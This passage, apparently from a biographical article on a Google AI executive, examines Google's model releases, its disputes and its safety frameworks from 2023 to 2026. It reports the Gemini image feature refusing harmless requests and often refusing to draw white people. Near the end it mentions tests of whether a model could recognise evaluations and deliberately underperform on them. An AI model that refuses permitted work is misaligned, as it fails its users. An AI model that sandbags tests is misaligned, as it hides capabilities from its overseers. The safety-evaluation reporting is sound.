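Google asked the court to dismiss Chatterjee's claims, calling the matter "a disagreement between scientists", according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected the request in July 2023, reasoning that an internal personnel matter could also involve a report of unlawful conduct. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Chung did not decide whether Google had committed fraud or retaliated against Chatterjee.

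The two sides told the court in May 2024 that they had settled the entire case. Chatterjee's allegations, including the one about Ghahramani's tweet, never went to trial.

### The crystal paper

The second dispute began with a November 2023 *Nature* paper, in which Google DeepMind researchers used AI to search for new crystals. They reported 2.2 million candidate structures that were stable relative to known materials, meaning they would not release energy by breaking down into those materials. When the researchers also compared the candidates with one another, about 380,000 remained stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

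Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a critique in April 2024. They called the approach promising but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the compounds they examined closely resembled known ones. Some contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely.

Ghahramani responded to the criticism the same month at a conference in London (Fortune, 2024). The moderator, Jeremy Kahn, said many of the materials would be hard to make and asked whether Google was overhyping what AI could do for science. Ghahramani said he did not think so, and that new materials could lead to better batteries, solar panels and medical devices. "We stand by the results of the paper", he said, adding that it had passed peer review at *Nature*. He described the challenge as part of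 "a healthy scientific process" in which researchers publish results, others question them and "hopefully the truth comes out".

He welcomed criticism in his reply but did not address its substance. He spoke of "2.2 million new stable crystals" without mentioning the far smaller number that remained among the most stable after the full comparison. Even for those, a stability calculation does not show how to make the material or whether it would be useful in a battery. Peer review does not resolve the objection either, because Cheetham and Seshadri were disputing how much the results mattered.

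### Who could publish the challenge, and who judged it

Cheetham and Seshadri could publish without Google's permission, and other chemists could judge their arguments, but Chatterjee and his Google colleagues needed the company's approval. Goldie and colleagues call the committee that turned Chatterjee's group down independent. According to Chatterjee, the manager who set it up reported to Dean, and its chairman reported to Dean indirectly. If that is right, people under Dean, an author of the *Nature* paper, decided whether Google employees could publish a rebuttal of it. Chatterjee says he raised this conflict of interest before the decision and that Google declined to create a more independent body.

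Google had a legitimate reason to be stricter with its own staff, since their paper would have carried the company's name and a poor one could have misled other researchers. But Chatterjee's team had asked in 2022 for the back-and-forth that Ghahramani praised in 2024. Google could have sent their draft to outside referees, who would have had no reason to protect Dean's paper.

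## 2023 to 2026: PaLM 2, Gemini and the release of models at Google DeepMind

Google launched PaLM 2, a language model for its products and business customers, on 10 May 2023, a few weeks after it announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind. Ghahramani signed the launch post, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), as a vice president of the merged lab. He wrote that larger neural networks had brought surprising new abilities, but that bigger was not simply better and that "research creativity is key to building great models". He also wrote that the merger would speed up progress, and that Gemini, a new model still in training, would follow "once fine-tuned and rigorously tested for safety".

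He did not explain what the tests would involve or what result would delay Gemini. He used "responsible" or "responsibly" three times. A year earlier he had written a paragraph about the AI Principles, but he did not mention them in this post, at least in the version that Google updated that September.

PaLM 2 also reached the public much faster than LaMDA had. Six months after Ghahramani defended Google's caution to the Associated Press, PaLM 2 was running in more than 25 products and features, including Gmail, Google Docs and the chatbot Bard. Google still released the riskier versions in stages. For example, it planned to offer Med-PaLM 2, which answers medical questions, to a small group of customers first.

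At a press briefing before PaLM 2's launch, Ghahramani said that "the larger is not always better" and that people should judge a model by using it, according to TechCrunch. This view is consistent with LaMDA's safety results, but it also gave Google a reason to disclose less. He declined to tell VentureBeat (2023) how many parameters PaLM 2 had, although Google had disclosed that the first PaLM had 540 billion. He was right that parameter count is a poor measure of ability, but outsiders can use it to estimate a model's training cost and check claims about its efficiency.

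Ghahramani was fairly candid about the problem of models making false statements. In *Google announces PaLM 2 AI language model, already powering 25 Google services*, he told The Verge that PaLM 2 improved on earlier models in the sense that Google was putting "a huge amount of effort" into measures of groundedness and attribution, but that the field "still has a ways to go". He described effort rather than a result, and gave no figure to compare with LaMDA's groundedness score.

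Google's technical report on PaLM 2 contained more on safety. The company's researchers had labelled a small part of the training text by how toxic it was, so that a developer could later use a label to request less toxic output. They reported that this gave some control over toxicity without weakening the model's other abilities.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, and in February 2024 it let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Users soon found that a request for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 could produce images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, and that the chatbot often refused to draw white people. Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

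Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, explained the fault in a company post the next day. Image generators learn from existing pictures and tend to copy their biases, for example by drawing nearly every company director as a white man. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical group. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

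Ghahramani addressed the failure in April, at the London conference where he also defended the crystal paper. According to Fortune's transcript of the panel, he said the guardrails "were clearly wrong" and that Google had admitted it. He defended their aim, saying that Google has users on every continent, so a picture of a nurse, a schoolteacher or a board member has to be relevant to people around the world. He said Google had withdrawn the feature to improve it and would bring it back in a form "more acceptable to more people". He called this part of a process in which developers release new tools and people find them sometimes useful and sometimes offensive. He thought it was "a healthy thing" that the whole field was grappling with such problems.

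His defence of the aim is reasonable for a request such as "a nurse", which leaves the person's appearance open, because a model that always draws the same kind of person serves many users badly. A request for a German soldier of 1943 leaves much less open, and Google's mistake was to apply a correction designed for open requests to specific ones like this. The faulty system would have scored well on a test that measured only how varied the people in its pictures were, which may be why "rigorous" testing did not prevent the failure. Google has not published the tests it ran on the feature.

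The feature returned at the end of August 2024, after about six months, with a new image model called Imagen 3. Google first offered it to paying subscribers using English, and did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

### Release and correction

There is a good argument for the method Ghahramani described. A company's own testers cannot think of everything millions of users will try, as Google had already learned with LaMDA, and some faults appear only in use.

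But users suffer from the faults that a company finds after release. In this case the harm was offence and some absurd pictures of history, which Google could stop by switching off one feature. Bad medical advice may do its damage before anyone reports it. If a model supplied the missing step in making a biological weapon, a correction the following week would be useless. Correcting faults after release therefore suits visible, reversible harms much better than catastrophic ones. It works especially badly for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because Google cannot recall the copies.

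Ghahramani was answering a question about pictures and did not claim the method would work for everything. Later, an audience member asked how to decide what level of risk to accept, but the moderator put that question to the other panellists. Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, said it depended on the context. He said it hardly matters if an algorithm puts the wrong jumper at the top of a shopping site, but in medicine the decision can be a matter of life or death.

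Koray Kavukcuoglu, to whom Ghahramani reported after the merger, put more emphasis on considering safety from the start. In remarks published by Google Cloud, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and bridges, and said of their designers, "we don't think about safety afterwards". The two men's views are compatible, since aircraft makers test before the first flight and also learn from accidents. But an aircraft needs a regulator's approval before it carries passengers, whereas Google decided for itself that Gemini was ready to generate images of people, and the public discovered after the release that it wasn't.

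### Who can afford to build the largest models

A journalist from The Times asked the same panel about the concentration of power in AI, given the computing resources that models require. Ghahramani said he was "not concerned about that myself". According to the Fortune transcript, he said that new companies seemed to arrive every week with state-of-the-art models, that open models, including some from Google, were lowering the barriers to entry, and that cloud companies made AI tools widely available. He granted that the very largest models were expensive to train, but said that once a company had trained one, others could build on it. He also said that "we'll have to see what happens over the next few years".

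Most of this is about who can use a large model, but the journalist had asked about the resources needed to build one. A start-up that uses another company's model through the cloud depends on that company's prices and terms, and the company can change or withdraw the model. Google is also one of the few large cloud providers, so some of the competitors he described were its customers. Open models are a better answer, because a start-up that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its maker does later.

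Evidence on training costs already cast some doubt on his view. In the month he spoke, Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time, had cost $191 million, compared with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Soon afterwards, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, an amount that very few companies can spend on a single model.

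Later events also gave his side some support. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, V3, that competed with the leading American ones, and it put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would need to spend. But DeepSeek still showed that a company could come close to the leaders for much less than they had spent.

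The British government asked Ghahramani to chair the Future of Compute Review, an independent study of the country's computing needs. His panel reported in March 2023, while he was still head of Brain. It found that Britain was falling behind other countries and recommended a national exascale computer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second, and, more urgently, at least 3,000 advanced AI chips for researchers.

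The two positions are in tension, though they do not contradict each other, because the review was about a country's researchers and the question in London was about the power of companies. If cloud services and open models gave everyone adequate access, the case for public computers would be much weaker. The review treated computing power as something that researchers lacked and the state had to supply, and the same shortage limits who can challenge Google.

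### The AI Principles of 2025

Google rewrote its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change. Google replaced the seven objectives of 2018 with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also removed all four exclusions, including the one on weapons.

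In the new text, Google still commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises human oversight and testing, and refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But Google could now weigh the benefits and risks of a system whose main purpose was to help a missile find its target and decide to build it, which the 2018 rules prohibited however useful a government thought the system.

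Manyika and Hassabis argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. This is a serious argument for some military work, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop every fixed limit, since it could have allowed defensive systems and kept the ban on others. In Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, the head of trust and safety, Laurie Richardson, described the rewriting only as an update to reflect Google's "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

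### The Frontier Safety Framework

For the most severe risks, Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework rather than relying on releasing models and correcting them afterward. It first published the framework in May 2024, a month after Ghahramani's remarks in London. The 17 April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. It also covers AI that speeds up AI research or is misaligned, meaning it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

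The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the least a model would have to be able to do. It calls this a Critical Capability Level.
2. It tests the model against that level before the first release outside the company. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time, since a determined attacker would do the same.
3. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level. This leaves a margin, so that a model should not pass the critical level unnoticed between one test and the next.
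4. If a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. It may protect the model's parameters against theft, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or monitor how people use it.
5. If the model has reached the critical level, Google must set out why the remaining risk is acceptable before a general release.

For example, if the critical level for cyberattacks were the ability to carry out a serious attack without expert help, Google might set the alert at the ability to complete most of the steps. If a model reached the alert, Google would have to look more closely before relying on the next version, though the model would not necessarily be dangerous. The 2026 text also adds Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe.

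This largely answers the objection about catastrophic harm, because the test comes before release. Several provisions weaken this safeguard. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. It requires protections against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. It may also release a model's parameters openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, even though nobody can reverse such a release.

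Google may also treat the added risk from releasing a model as low if a rival's public model is equally capable but poorly protected. For a single release this makes sense, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google partly acknowledges this, writing that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it makes the final judgement itself.

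### Safety documents from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Outsiders can check these judgements only if Google publishes its evidence in time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and limits, about three weeks later. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated that May, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened in June, almost three months after people began using the model.

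In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. They accused Google of breaking commitments on safety and transparency made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by outside testers. Its defence depended heavily on calling the model "experimental", a label that leads users to expect faults but doesn't reduce the harm the model can do.

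Google did better with the next generation. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which gives the results of its tests for severe risks. According to the *Progress Report*, Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to the model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research.

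Google returned to staged release with Gemini 4 Argon. It gave the model to cybersecurity defenders first, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. This let defenders use it before most attackers had access. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's safety and security work.

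Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing in each of the first three areas. Google found that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from end to end, although it was automating parts of the work with people still involved. The researchers also examined whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. A model that hid an ability this way could appear to be below every threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework. The report is far more informative than the 2.5 Pro card, though Google still chose most of the tests and decided what to publish.

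Google announced a stronger model, Carbon, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and made it widely available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

### Who is responsible for safety, and Ghahramani's current role

Several other people hold the main safety roles at Google DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research and projects against the AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads another council, which focuses on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Anca Dragan, who co-signed the Argon safety post, directs research on safety and on alignment, which means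 making models act as their developers intend.

A separate launch review forum approves the release of models. Google's senior managers and members of its parent company's board discuss the long-term risks of AGI in another council. The *Progress Report* does not list the forum's members, so it is unclear whether Ghahramani has any say in releases.

His own duties are hard to establish. MIT Technology Review listed him as a speaker at its EmTech AI conference in 2025, but the biography it gave does not say which teams he runs or mention robotics or education. In October 2026 Reuters reported "a leadership shakeup" at the lab, in a story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It is not clear whether the shakeup changed his job.

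Ghahramani is not known to have commented publicly on the 2025 AI Principles, the Frontier Safety Framework or the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there is no known account of what he said at EmTech. His remarks in London in April 2024 are his latest substantial public statement on how Google should release its models.
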